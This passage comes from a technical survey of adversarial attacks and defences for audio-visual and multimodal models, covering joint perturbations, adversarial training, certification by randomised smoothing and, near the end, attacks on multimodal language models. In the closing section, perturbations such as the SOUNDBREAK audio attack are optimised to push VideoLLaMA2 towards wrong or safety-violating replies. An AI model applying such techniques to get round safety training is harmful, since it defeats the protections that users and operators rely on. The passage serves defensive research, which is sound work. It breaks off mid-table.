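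A joint attack can also make the false content consistent across sound and video. Someone could replace the voice with one that speaks other words and redraw the lips to match. The streams would then correctly pass a synchronisation check, which measures agreement and not truth. Such a forgery falls outside the usual threat model because it is no longer a small perturbation. However, the model does cover small, hidden changes that move the features of both inputs towards the same wrong event. Odd-one-out fusion could make this kind of attack more effective, because if two of three inputs support the false event, the system may discard the unaltered one.

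How likely this is depends on what the attacker can reach. Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that physically unconnected sensors rarely fail at the same time. Their argument is reasonable for faults, and perhaps for an attacker who has to fool a camera and a microphone in the same room. It is much less reassuring for an uploaded video, where picture and sound arrive in one file and the same person can edit both.

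### Rain, crowds and broken microphones

Picture and sound can also degrade together without an attacker. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of such cases, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, each affecting picture and sound in related ways. For example, rain adds drops to the frames and the noise of heavy rain to the soundtrack, while smoke adds a grey haze and sirens.

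At the highest severity of corruption, three models trained for audio-visual recognition lost between 22 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds, and the best of them still got 63.7% right. On VGGSound they lost 28 to 38 points. These losses are serious, but anyone would notice the corruption. Tian and Xu's joint PGD attack reduced an older and weaker model's accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds to 0.77% with almost invisible changes to the picture. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect such a gap because an attacker deliberately picks changes that mislead the model, whereas natural corruption such as rain isn't aimed at it. Good accuracy under natural corruption is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attack.

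The benchmark also shows the importance of having one good input. Maharana and colleagues tested READ, which, like an adaptive defence, adjusts how the model combines picture and sound while it is in use. READ copes well when only one input is corrupted but struggles when both are, even though no attacker is involved.

Ordinary faults can cause false alarms in a detector that looks for disagreement between picture and sound. One of the corruptions imitates a person fumbling with the equipment by rotating the frames and silencing the sound at random moments, which a synchronisation check could easily flag as an attack. Even in undamaged videos, the two may not match, and Tian and Xu note that picture and sound aren't fully related in some Kinetics-Sounds clips. Ma and colleagues compared attacked clips only with clean ones, not with clips that were merely noisy or out of time, so their AUC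 doesn't show how often the detector would mistake a fault such as a bad microphone for an attack.

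## Training one model to resist attacks on several inputs

A detector that compares picture and sound does not make the recognition model any harder to fool. Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. For a model that takes video and sound, those examples should include joint attacks.

### The min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training for images as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. Zhang and colleagues write the audio-visual version with two perturbations, δ_v for the video and δ_a for the audio:

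$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta_v,\,\delta_a}\;L\big(F(x_v+\delta_v,\,x_a+\delta_a;\,\theta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_v\|_p\le\varepsilon_v,\;\;\|\delta_a\|_p\le\varepsilon_a$$

F is the model, θ its parameters, y the correct label and L the loss. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches for the pair of perturbations that increases the loss the most. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce that loss, and the two steps alternate throughout training. In practice the inner step is PGD or a similar attack, so the model learns to resist only the perturbations that attack finds.

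Using one search for both perturbations matters because separate attacks can pull the model towards different wrong answers. For example, the easiest way to spoil a cellist's sound might be to make it resemble a guitar, while the easiest way to spoil the picture might be to make it resemble a violin. A joint attack can make both resemble a guitar, even if that is the second-best choice for the picture. A model trained only on separate attacks might never be trained on such a clip.

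The inner step also takes most of the computation. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Ten steps of PGD add ten more of each, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Video makes each pass slower because it contains so many values. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames per second and 224×224 pixels contain about 37.6 million values, while ten seconds of sound at 16 kHz contain 160,000. Tian and Xu's model used one frame per clip, so this problem hardly affected it. A defender can save time by using fewer attack steps or fewer frames, but a weaker attack during training usually produces a weaker defence.

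### Attacking what stays the same through a clip

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much of a clip a model needs. When they hid random stretches making up less than 20% of Kinetics-Sounds clips, the model still named at least half of the events correctly. Hiding parts of the picture lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points more than hiding parts of the sound. Neighbouring moments in a video evidently repeat much of the same information. This makes the model tolerant of gaps, but it also means a perturbation fitted to a few moments may work on the rest.

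Their temporal invariance attack uses this repetition. At each moment t, it averages the audio features into one number and the visual features into another, then measures how much each number varies over the clip:

$$L_R=\operatorname{Var}_t\big[\overline{f_a(x_a+\delta_a)}(t)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_t\big[\overline{f_v(x_v+\delta_v)}(t)\big]$$

The attack is designed to raise the classification loss while keeping L_R low. A perturbation that gives averages of 2, 2, 2, 2 over four moments is better for this purpose than one that gives 0, 4, 0, 4, because its variance is 0 instead of 4. This is meant to steer the perturbation towards whatever persists through the clip, such as the shape of the cello, which other models are likely to rely on too. The attack also scales, masks, blurs and mixes the inputs at random, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on fine detail. L_R is a crude measure,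 because the average stays the same when a rise in one feature cancels a fall in another.

The modality misalignment attack lowers L_M, the cosine similarity between the audio and visual features of the attacked clip. Zhang and colleagues based it on a link between low similarity and transfer, which they found by comparing only four existing attacks. The causation could also run the other way, because an attack that badly distorts the features will probably also reduce their similarity. The combined attack maximises the classification loss minus weighted L_R and L_M terms.

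They tested it on eight models with different visual networks, audio networks and fusion steps. The attack success rate here is the share of attacked clips that a model gets wrong, apparently including clips it would have got wrong anyway, so the lower figures are hard to interpret. FGSM examples made on one model had a success rate of 31.7% on the other seven, but Tian and Xu's undefended model already got about 28% of clean Kinetics-Sounds clips wrong. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the results of the combined attack. It succeeded on 95.2% of clips across all eight models when made on a single model, and when made on seven at once, it always succeeded against the eighth, whichever model they held out.

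Of 100 clips made on such models, 74 also led the much larger VideoLLaMA2, a language model that accepts video and audio, to misidentify the source of the sound. PAM, an earlier attack designed for images, succeeded with 41.

### One perturbation for a whole segment

To reduce the computation needed for training, Zhang and colleagues cut each clip into segments and pick some frames at random from each. For each segment, they compute one perturbation that works on all the picked frames and add it to every frame. If a clip has 100 frames in ten segments and the attack uses two frames from each, it processes 20 frames per step instead of 100. They also make several altered copies of each picked frame, which adds back some of the computation. With five copies of each, the attack in this example would process 100 frames per step.

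Sharing one perturbation across a segment also restricts the attack, because the perturbation can't be tailored to each frame. The inner maximisation therefore finds less damaging perturbations than a frame-by-frame attacker might. Sampling more frames improved the defence but lengthened training, and beyond a certain point the improvement was small.

The second part of the method is a curriculum meant to stop the model from overfitting to one attack. The training hides a random share of each clip and switches off a random share of the fusion layer. Both shares and the number of attack steps start low and rise together over a cycle, which then repeats.

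Most of the benefit seems to come from the hiding rather than the schedule. On one of the eight models, a constant 20% for both shares improved robustness by 3.8 points over standard adversarial training. Raising the shares linearly from 5% to 20% added another 0.8 points, and a smoother cosine schedule added 1.4. Some settings made things worse, including a constant 5% for both.

### How much the training helped

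On average, the complete method was 2.28 points more robust on Kinetics-Sounds than the next best defence, which combines adversarial training with the certified method of Yang, Wei and colleagues. On MIT-MUSIC the margin was 2.2 points. These gains are small, and the test favoured the new method because Zhang and colleagues measured robustness with their own combined attack and used the same attack loss in training. The model with standard adversarial training was trained on ten-step PGD, so it was tested on an attack it had not been trained on. A fairer test would have used an attack that was new to all the defences. The much larger gap between defences with and without adversarial training is more convincing, because it separates whole families of methods.

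The comparison also covers only attacked clips. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and a gain of two points under attack would not be worth losing five points on ordinary video.

Another reason for caution about the attack is that Zhang and colleagues found iterated FGSM did not always beat a single FGSM step, even on the model it was made for. Extra steps should help an attacker who has the model's gradients, and in Tian and Xu's tests PGD was far more damaging than FGSM. A poorly chosen step size could explain Zhang and colleagues' result. If the same problem affected the tests of the defended models, those models are less robust than they appear.

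### The same similarity in an attack and a defence

During training, Tian and Xu's defence changes how the model represents every clip, while the misalignment attack leaves the model unchanged and moves the features of one clip. The defence therefore doesn't amount to carrying out the attack in advance, even though both lower the same quantity.

A two-dimensional example shows why a low similarity need not be a weakness. Suppose a separated model represents a cello's picture as an arrow pointing north and its sound as an arrow pointing south, while a guitar's picture points east and its sound west. Each picture then has a cosine similarity of −1 with its sound. To make the cello's picture look like a guitar's, the attacker has to turn its arrow from north to east. That raises its similarity with the cello's sound to 0, so the misalignment term works against the attack.

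The attacker can drop that term and maximise the classification loss alone. The separated model may therefore resist the misalignment attack without being robust in general. This fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which Tian and Xu's defence was among the weaker ones, those without adversarial training. Those results came from white-box attacks on the defended models, so they don't show whether separation makes it easier for attacks from other models to transfer. Testing that would take two models that differ only in the separation term.

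### Encoders with one shared space

Encoders such as ImageBind do the opposite of Tian and Xu's training, placing a photograph of a dog, its bark and the word "dog" close together. UniBind and LanguageBind follow the same design. Such an encoder φ can classify an input without any training for the task. It compares the input's embedding with a fixed embedding t_c for each class c, usually made from text, and picks the most similar:

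$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_c\;\cos\big(\varphi(x),\,t_c\big)$$

Many applications can build on one encoder, so they all inherit its weaknesses. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets. ESC-50 is a collection of everyday sounds in 50 classes, so random guessing would score 2%.

| Encoder | Input | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBind | ImageNet images | 82.9% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
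| | ESC-50 sounds | 70.6% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| ImageBind | ImageNet images | 73.1% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | ESC-50 sounds | 57.1% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| LanguageBind | ImageNet images | 75.4% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| | ESC-50 sounds | 94.7% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

At the smallest budget, UniBind lost about 95% of its original accuracy on images and 89% on sounds. Every encoder in the table kept slightly more accuracy on sounds than on images. UniBind's accuracy on point clouds, the 3D scans used in robotics, fell from 71.8% to 0% at the same budget. The researchers who ran these tests concluded that inputs other than images are especially fragile, which the results support for point clouds but not for sounds. The comparison between images and sounds is rough, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the same ε allows different amounts of damage to an image and a sound.

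### Small heads on a frozen encoder

In 2025, the same researchers proposed adversarial calibration, a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged. It adds a small network, or head, after the encoder for each type of input. In the first stage, a head h₁ learns to reproduce the encoder's embeddings of clean inputs. In the second, a new head h₂ trains on embeddings of attacked inputs, using one of three losses.

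The L2 loss pulls the head's output for an attacked input x′ towards h₁'s output for the clean original x:

$$L_{2}=\big\|h_2(\varphi(x'))-h_1(\varphi(x))\big\|_2^2$$

The cross-entropy loss trains the head to put x′ closest to the fixed embedding of the right class. InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, only trains the head to make its output for x′ more similar to the clean original of x′ than to the other inputs in the batch.

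Most heads took less than three hours to train on a single graphics card, and the video head took about 16. One reason is that the researchers made the adversarial examples in advance, with the strongest budget of 8/255. In the min–max problem, the inner step updates the attack as the model learns. Here it runs only once, before h₂ has learned anything, so the head trains on a fixed set of attacks.

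They also tested a lighter version with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the weights from the first stage and learns only a small correction to them. The table gives UniBind's results at 8/255.

| Head | Images, clean | Images, attacked | Sounds, clean | Sounds, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 0.3% | 70.6% | 1.5% |
| L2 | 74.4% | 2.7% | 19.5% | 30.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 63.8% | 4.7% | 40.1% | 48.3% |
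| InfoNCE | 82.8% | 5.3% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| L2 with LoRA | 81.8% | 2.4% | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| Cross-entropy with LoRA | 60.5% | 4.1% | 70.5% | 2.3% |
| InfoNCE with LoRA | 82.8% | 5.3% | 71.1% | 2.9% |

The headline claim is an improvement of up to 47.3% at ε = 4/255, with under 1% of the parameters trained and clean accuracy preserved or improved. The detailed results include larger gains at that budget, such as on LLVIP, a set of thermal images, where the cross-entropy head raised accuracy from 1.6% to 97.6%. On sounds, however, no single head achieved all of the claimed results. The cross-entropy head gained 42.4 points at 4/255 but lost 30.5 points on clean recordings. With LoRA, it kept its clean accuracy but scored only 4.1% under attack. On ImageNet, no version reached 6% at 8/255.

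The loss of clean accuracy points to a gap in the reasoning behind the second stage, which uses attacked inputs only. The researchers justify leaving out clean ones with the triangle inequality:

$$\|h_2(\varphi(x'))-\varphi(x)\|_2\le\|h_2(\varphi(x'))-h_1(\varphi(x))\|_2+\|h_1(\varphi(x))-\varphi(x)\|_2$$

Training makes both terms on the right small, so the head maps an attacked input close to its clean embedding. The inequality is correct, but it does not constrain where h₂ maps a clean input. With the L2 loss, accuracy on clean sounds fell to 19.5%, well below the accuracy on attacked ones.

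### Accuracy that rises under attack

The value of these results depends on whether the attacker attacked the encoder together with its new head or only the original encoder. The pattern of the results strongly suggests that the attacker used only the original encoder.

With the cross-entropy head, accuracy on LLVIP rose with the attack budget, from 74.5% on clean images to 93.0% at 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255. This should never happen when the attack is computed through the head. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, including no change at all, so a competent attacker can always keep accuracy at or below the clean level.

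The LLVIP result may come from the dataset having only two classes, person and background. At 8/255 the original encoder got only 0.2% of the attacked images right, so reversing its answer for every attacked image would give 99.8% accuracy. The head seems to have learned to do something similar, by recognising the traces that this attack leaves in the embedding and correcting for them. A head can't simply reverse the answer when there are 50 classes of sound, but accuracy there also rose, from 35.4% at the smallest budget to 48.3% at the largest.

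The encoders are public, so an attacker might download one, prepare adversarial examples, and use them against a product without knowing that its owner has added a head. In that case the heads still offer some protection, at least for sounds. An attacker who knows about the head can easily compute the gradient through a few extra layers. Someone who can't get the head could train a substitute in a few hours, as the defenders did, and hope that the attack transfers.

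The same figures would have been far more important if the attack had gone through the head, because they would have shown that, without retraining, a fragile encoder can support a robust sound classifier.

### What a head cannot recover

There is a basic limit on what any head can do, because it receives the embedding and never the input itself. If an attacked photograph of a cat has the same embedding as some clean photograph of a dog, then for every possible head h,

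$$\varphi(x_{\text{cat}}+\delta)=\varphi(x_{\text{dog}})\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;h\big(\varphi(x_{\text{cat}}+\delta)\big)=h\big(\varphi(x_{\text{dog}})\big)$$

The head has to give both the same answer, and one of those answers will be wrong.

Suppose an embedding is a single number, with clean cats at +1 and clean dogs at −1, and an attacker can move it by up to 3. An attack on the original encoder moves each embedding the full distance, which puts cats at −2 and dogs at +2. A head can learn to reverse its answer for values beyond 1.5 in either direction, since only attacks produce them, and it would then classify every clean image and every one of these attacked images correctly. But an attacker who knows about the head can move a cat only as far as −1, where its embedding is identical to a clean dog's, so no head can classify it correctly without getting clean dogs wrong.

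The example may also explain why accuracy rose with the budget. If the attacker could move the embedding by only 2.2, attacked cats would land at −1.2, closer to the clean dogs, and the head would separate the two less reliably.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, and two will rarely coincide exactly. A head can help when the encoder still separates attacked cat inputs from attacked dog inputs but the fixed class embeddings put the boundary in the wrong place. But attackers can steer embeddings deliberately, as Dou and colleagues did with CrossFire. The developers of adversarial calibration concede that a frozen encoder may not be enough if an attack badly corrupts its embeddings.

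### Retraining the encoder instead

The remaining option is to change the encoder so that small perturbations no longer move the embedding far. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this for CLIP, an encoder for images and text. Many models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP as a frozen component, so a hardened version could protect them too. Their fine-tuning is unsupervised, meaning that it needs no labels. The original encoder φ₀ can supply the target instead:

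$$\min_{\varphi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This is again a min–max problem, with the attack aimed at the encoder being trained. Keeping φ₀(x) as the target also matters for models that use the encoder, because they rely on each image having roughly the same embedding as before.

*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) applies a related idea to encoders that bind pictures, sound and other sensor data for use in robots. Lu argues that earlier defences brought modest gains, and often made the encoder worse at tasks it had not trained for, because they compared clean and attacked features within CLIP-style encoders and neglected the links to other types of input. RLBind first fine-tunes the visual encoder on pairs of clean and attacked images, again without labels, and then aligns features across input types. Hardening the visual encoder does not by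 itself protect the audio encoder, so an attacker who can no longer move a photograph's features towards "tiger" in the shared space may still be able to move a recording's features there.

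## Guarantees that cover both inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks its developers can generate, but a stronger attack may still break it. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's output for a given input. The proof holds against later attacks that stay within the budget, but it doesn't cover changes outside it.

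Certification methods that track the range of possible values through a network layer by layer have struggled with large networks. Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals, so it applies to both image and audio models. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

### A vote over noisy copies

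Smoothing takes a classifier f and an input x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of x, and classifies the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the most votes, and the certificate applies to g, not to f.

Suppose f gives class A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The proof finds how far the cloud can move before A could lose its majority:

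1. Of all the classifiers that give A a share p of the original cloud, consider the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, its boundary is flat and at right angles to δ.
2. Only the noise along δ then matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For a share p of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of the bell curve below it.
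3. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, so A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).
4. A keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary.

Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the prediction can't change within the radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p alone. The formula uses only the top class and assumes a single rival gets all the other votes. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender counts the votes in a sample and uses a cautious lower bound on p. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%.

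### How much a radius of 0.58 covers

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice in tests of image defences, can change all 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image. The ℓ2 length of that change can reach

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 12.2$$

This is 21 times the certified radius. A change that affects every value equally fits within the radius of 0.58 only if it moves each one by less than half a brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The same radius allows a single value to change by 148 steps if the others stay fixed. An attack at 8/255 may still fail against the smoothed classifier, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

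More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The number of noisy copies also limits the radius that can be proved. At a 0.1% risk of error, the largest provable radius with 100 copies is 1.5σ, even if the vote is unanimous. It rises to 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and to only about 4.3σ with a million.

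### Certificates for sound

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) certified classifiers of one-second spoken keywords (Speech Commands) and five-second environmental sounds (ESC-50). The third column counts every clip that the smoothed classifier classified correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Recordings | σ | Correct and certified | Median radius | Radius relative to the recording |
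|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 0.008 | −84 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.1% | 0.064 | −66 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 0.008 | −91 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.5% | 0.064 | −73 dB |

The accuracy is high, but the certified changes are tiny. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were on average 31 dB quieter than the speech, whereas the largest median radius here is 66 dB below it. (The comparison is rough, since one figure compares peaks and the other total energy.)

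The two collections have the same median radius because both medians reached 3.2σ, the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify. Every noisy copy of the median clip got the same label, so its true radius may be larger. Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB gap between the collections to differences in waveform energy. They had set every clip to the same average loudness, and ESC-50's clips are five times as long as the other collection's, which would produce a gap of 7 dB.

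They could probably have used more noise, because raising σ eightfold hardly affected accuracy on keywords. But certifying changes 31 dB below a one-second clip with 10,000 samples would require noise slightly louder than the speech. Removing the noise before classification, as AudioPure does, helps certify larger changes.

Park and colleagues' main point is that an audio certificate covers only the representation that receives the noise. When they added noise to a log-mel spectrogram instead of the waveform, certified accuracy on ESC-50 at σ = 0.02 rose from 65.5% to 68.4%. This doesn't mean recordings are better protected, because the spectrogram takes the logarithm of each band's loudness, so a tiny change to the waveform can cause a large change in a quiet band.

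If a system clips the noisy waveform to a fixed range before classifying it, the certificate can still be valid, but only for the clipping step and classifier together. On Speech Commands, clipping lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1%.

### One budget for a picture and a sound

Separate certificates for the picture and the sound don't add up to a joint one. Each assumes that the other input is clean, so an attacker who uses both budgets in full may change the answer. A joint certificate requires noise on both inputs at once. If the picture gets noise of size σ_v and the sound gets σ_a, dividing each input by its own noise level turns the problem back into the one that Cohen and colleagues solved. The answer is safe as long as

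$$\left(\frac{\|\delta_v\|_2}{\sigma_v}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\|\delta_a\|_2}{\sigma_a}\right)^2<\Phi^{-1}(p)^2$$

With σ_v = 0.25, σ_a = 0.02 and p = 0.99, the guarantee holds if an attacker changes the picture alone by up to 0.58 or the sound alone by up to 0.047. It doesn't cover both maximum changes together, which make the left side of the inequality twice the limit. If the attacker changes the picture by half its maximum, the guarantee still covers sound changes up to 87% of theirs. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes asymmetric versions of smoothing that certify stretched regions like this one.

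Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *MMCert*, which they describe as the first certified defence for multimodal models. They assume the attacker can change only a limited number of elements in each input, such as pixels, video frames or audio samples, but can change those elements by any amount. MMCert repeatedly draws a small random selection from each input separately and classifies it, then takes a vote over the results.

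An attack can affect only the selections that contain a changed element. If the inputs have n₁ and n₂ elements, MMCert keeps k₁ and k₂ of them, and the attacker changes r₁ and r₂, then the share of untouched selections is

$$q=\frac{\binom{n_1-r_1}{k_1}}{\binom{n_1}{k_1}}\times\frac{\binom{n_2-r_2}{k_2}}{\binom{n_2}{k_2}}$$

In the worst case, every other selection switches from the winning class A to the runner-up B. A's share falls by 1 − q and B's rises by 1 − q, so, apart from a tiny rounding correction, the prediction is safe if

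$$p_A-p_B\ge 2(1-q)$$

Here p_A is a lower bound on A's share and p_B is an upper bound on B's. Because q is a product, each changed video frame reduces the number of changes to the sound that the guarantee can cover.

### Eight frames and eight audio samples

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a collection of videos in which actors speak with different emotions. The model picked one of seven emotions from 3.6 seconds of picture and sound. Each vote used 5 of the 108 video frames and 1,000 of the 79,380 audio elements, and each prediction took 100 votes. When the attacker could change eight elements of each input, MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips. Randomised ablation, an earlier method that draws from a single list combining both inputs, guaranteed a correct answer for none of them.

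This guarantee protects the video substantially but the audio hardly at all. The attacker may completely replace eight video frames, about a quarter of a second. Wang and colleagues also call the audio elements frames, but each is a single sample, since 79,380 of them in 3.6 seconds is 22,050 per second, a standard sampling rate. Eight samples last about 0.4 milliseconds, whereas the usual attacks on speech alter nearly every sample in the recording.

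Certified accuracy fell to zero at ten changed elements per input because 100 votes, even if unanimous, can't prove the lead over the runner-up that the formula requires. That lead rises from 78 percentage points at eight changes to 93 at ten. Unlimited votes would extend the guarantee to at most 11 changes per input. If the image were unaltered, the limit for the sound would be 54 samples, or about 2.5 milliseconds. Smaller selections would tolerate more changes but give the model less information.

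### How reliance on one input shrinks the joint radius

Vote-based certificates treat the model as given. Yang, Wei and colleagues instead asked what makes a fused model's radius large or small. When the attacker may change both inputs, their lower bound on the smallest successful change becomes

$$\frac{c_a\zeta_a+c_v\zeta_v+\beta}{\sqrt{(c_a\tau_a)^2+(c_v\tau_v)^2}}$$

with the same symbols as in their formula for an attack on the sound alone. In the cello example, the picture contributed 3 points and the sound 1, and the sound's sensitivity cₐτₐ was 8. Suppose the picture's sensitivity is 2. The joint radius is then 4/√68, or 0.49, barely below the 0.5 for an attack on the sound alone. Making the picture twice as stable would raise it only to 0.50. Halving the weight on the sound would raise it to 0.78, even though the model would lose half a point of evidence for the cello.

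Ordinary training tends to make this fraction smaller. When one input is easy to learn from, the model gives it a large weight and learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. The large weight increases the denominator, and the small margin reduces the numerator.

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) addresses both problems. It first trains the model with an extra loss term that enlarges the weaker input's margin, then freezes the networks and adjusts only the weights on the two inputs to increase the bound. The table gives accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds under ℓ2 PGD, with a budget of 0.5 for the joint attack and 1.0 for attacks on one input.

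| Training | Clean | Both attacked | Picture attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 46.8% | 68.2% | 32.7% |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2% | 60.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% |

CRMT improved accuracy on clean clips by more than ten points and made attacks on the sound much less effective. Despite the method's name, its robustness was measured under particular attacks, and a better attack could reduce it. Turning the bound into a certificate requires a reliable limit on τ for each input. Yang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that finding this limit takes a lot of computation, and Cohen and colleagues note that such limits tend to be very loose for large networks.

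### A joint certificate for text and images

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certified a safety filter that processes a text and an image together. Their method covers changes to words and pixels, but they did not test it on sound. Their main test used memes in which the text and the image are each harmless but the combination is hateful, so certifying each input separately would not be enough.

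The method replaces words at random and adds Gaussian noise to the image. As in the proof for images, it looks for the worst filter that fits the observed votes. This filter labels a noisy text–image pair "unsafe" only if the attack makes that pair relatively unlikely. How unlikely a pair becomes depends on the text and the image together, and Delattre and colleagues prove that separate thresholds for the two can't generally reproduce the worst case. With words alone, the calculation has discrete jumps, but the continuous image noise smooths them out, leaving one equation with one unknown.

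The comparison used 100 examples for which at least one method could prove a guarantee. Smoothing only the image gave an average ℓ2 radius of 3.99 but no protection for the text. Smoothing only the text covered an average of 3.26 added tokens (words or parts of words). The joint method covered an image radius of 3.76 together with one added token. When the text budget was measured instead, it covered 3.07 tokens. On the full set of memes, with σ = 0.5, the joint method certified 38% against three added tokens and an image change of 0.5. An MMCert-style baseline certified none, whatever share of each input it kept.

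These radii are much larger than those for ImageNet, mostly because the voting rule is different. The filter flags an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies seem unsafe, so an attacker has to make almost every copy look safe. With σ = 1, an input that seems unsafe in half its copies gets a radius of 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. However, a few mistaken verdicts among thousands of copies can flag a harmless input.

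### What a certified prediction costs

An ordinary prediction takes one run of the model, while MMCert takes 100 and Park and colleagues used 10,100 for each certificate. Delattre and colleagues' filter is a large vision-language model. With 10,000 noisy copies, it took about 156 seconds per input to certify the image alone on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. The joint certificate took about 500 seconds, so one card could process roughly 170 inputs a day. A faster version took 44 seconds but lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

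A developer can't do this computation once in advance, because each certificate applies to a single input. Certifying a test set gives an estimate of how often the guarantee will hold, but the system still has to take a vote on every new recording or video.

### Changes outside the budget

Norms measure how much the input values change, which is a poor guide to many changes that matter in practice. People barely notice an echo at a tenth of the speech's amplitude (20 dB below it), but it is about 200 times as large as the largest median radius that Park and colleagues certified for keywords. Playing a recording through a loudspeaker adds many such echoes and shifts the waveform in time, so none of these audio certificates covers an attack over the air.

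Adversarial patches are also far too large for the ℓ2 certificates. A patch of 50×50 pixels that changes each colour value by half its range has an ℓ2 length of about 43. A certificate that limits the number of changed pixels could cover such a patch, but only if the limit is at least 2,500.

Most of these methods also certify a single label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to certify a complete system, from combining the inputs to writing a reply.

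Delattre and colleagues' joint method certified an average of just 0.33 changed tokens when the attacker could replace any tokens in the text instead of only adding some at the end. They explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to turn an unsafe prompt into a safe one. When that happens, the filter should change its answer, so a certificate that covered the change would guarantee a mistake.

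## Protecting large models that take images, audio and text

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so the most an attacker can get from it is a wrong label. A multimodal large language model reads pictures, sound and text and writes a reply, which gives the attacker more to aim for. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* sorts 65 studies by the attacker's main goal. In 20 of them the attacker wants wrong answers, in 21 harmful replies that the model's safety training should prevent, in 14 control over what the model does, and in 11 to corrupt its training. (One study counts twice.)

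The first two goals fit one formula. Let U be the set of replies that the attacker would accept, such as every wrong answer to a question or every reply that breaks the safety rules. The attacker then looks for perturbations within the budgets that make such a reply as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\Pr\big[F(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)\in U\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_i$$

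U is usually large, which makes the search easier than forcing one exact transcript. The attacker can also leave most of the inputs unchanged. If the best image attack works 10% of the time and the best audio attack works 90% of the time, the attacker will use audio, and a better image defence would not lower the attacker's success rate. Of the 65 studies, 58 cover attacks on images or video and only nine cover attacks on audio.

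### One sound added to every video

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, tested what an attacker can do through the soundtrack alone. (This is a different Hussain from the one behind WaveGuard.) The attacker had full access to the main target, VideoLLaMA2. The researchers optimised a single ten-second sound, starting from a recording of bells, and added it to every clip, looping it for longer clips.

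They tried six optimisation objectives. One lowers the probability of the right answer, and another pushes the audio encoder's output away from its output for the clean clip. Three act on attention, which is how the model weighs the parts of its input. The last changes the model's internal states in every layer. The table gives results on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, from the AVQA collection. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

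| What the attack changes | Attack success rate | Strength of the original sound relative to the added one |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 10.3% | −11.48 dB |
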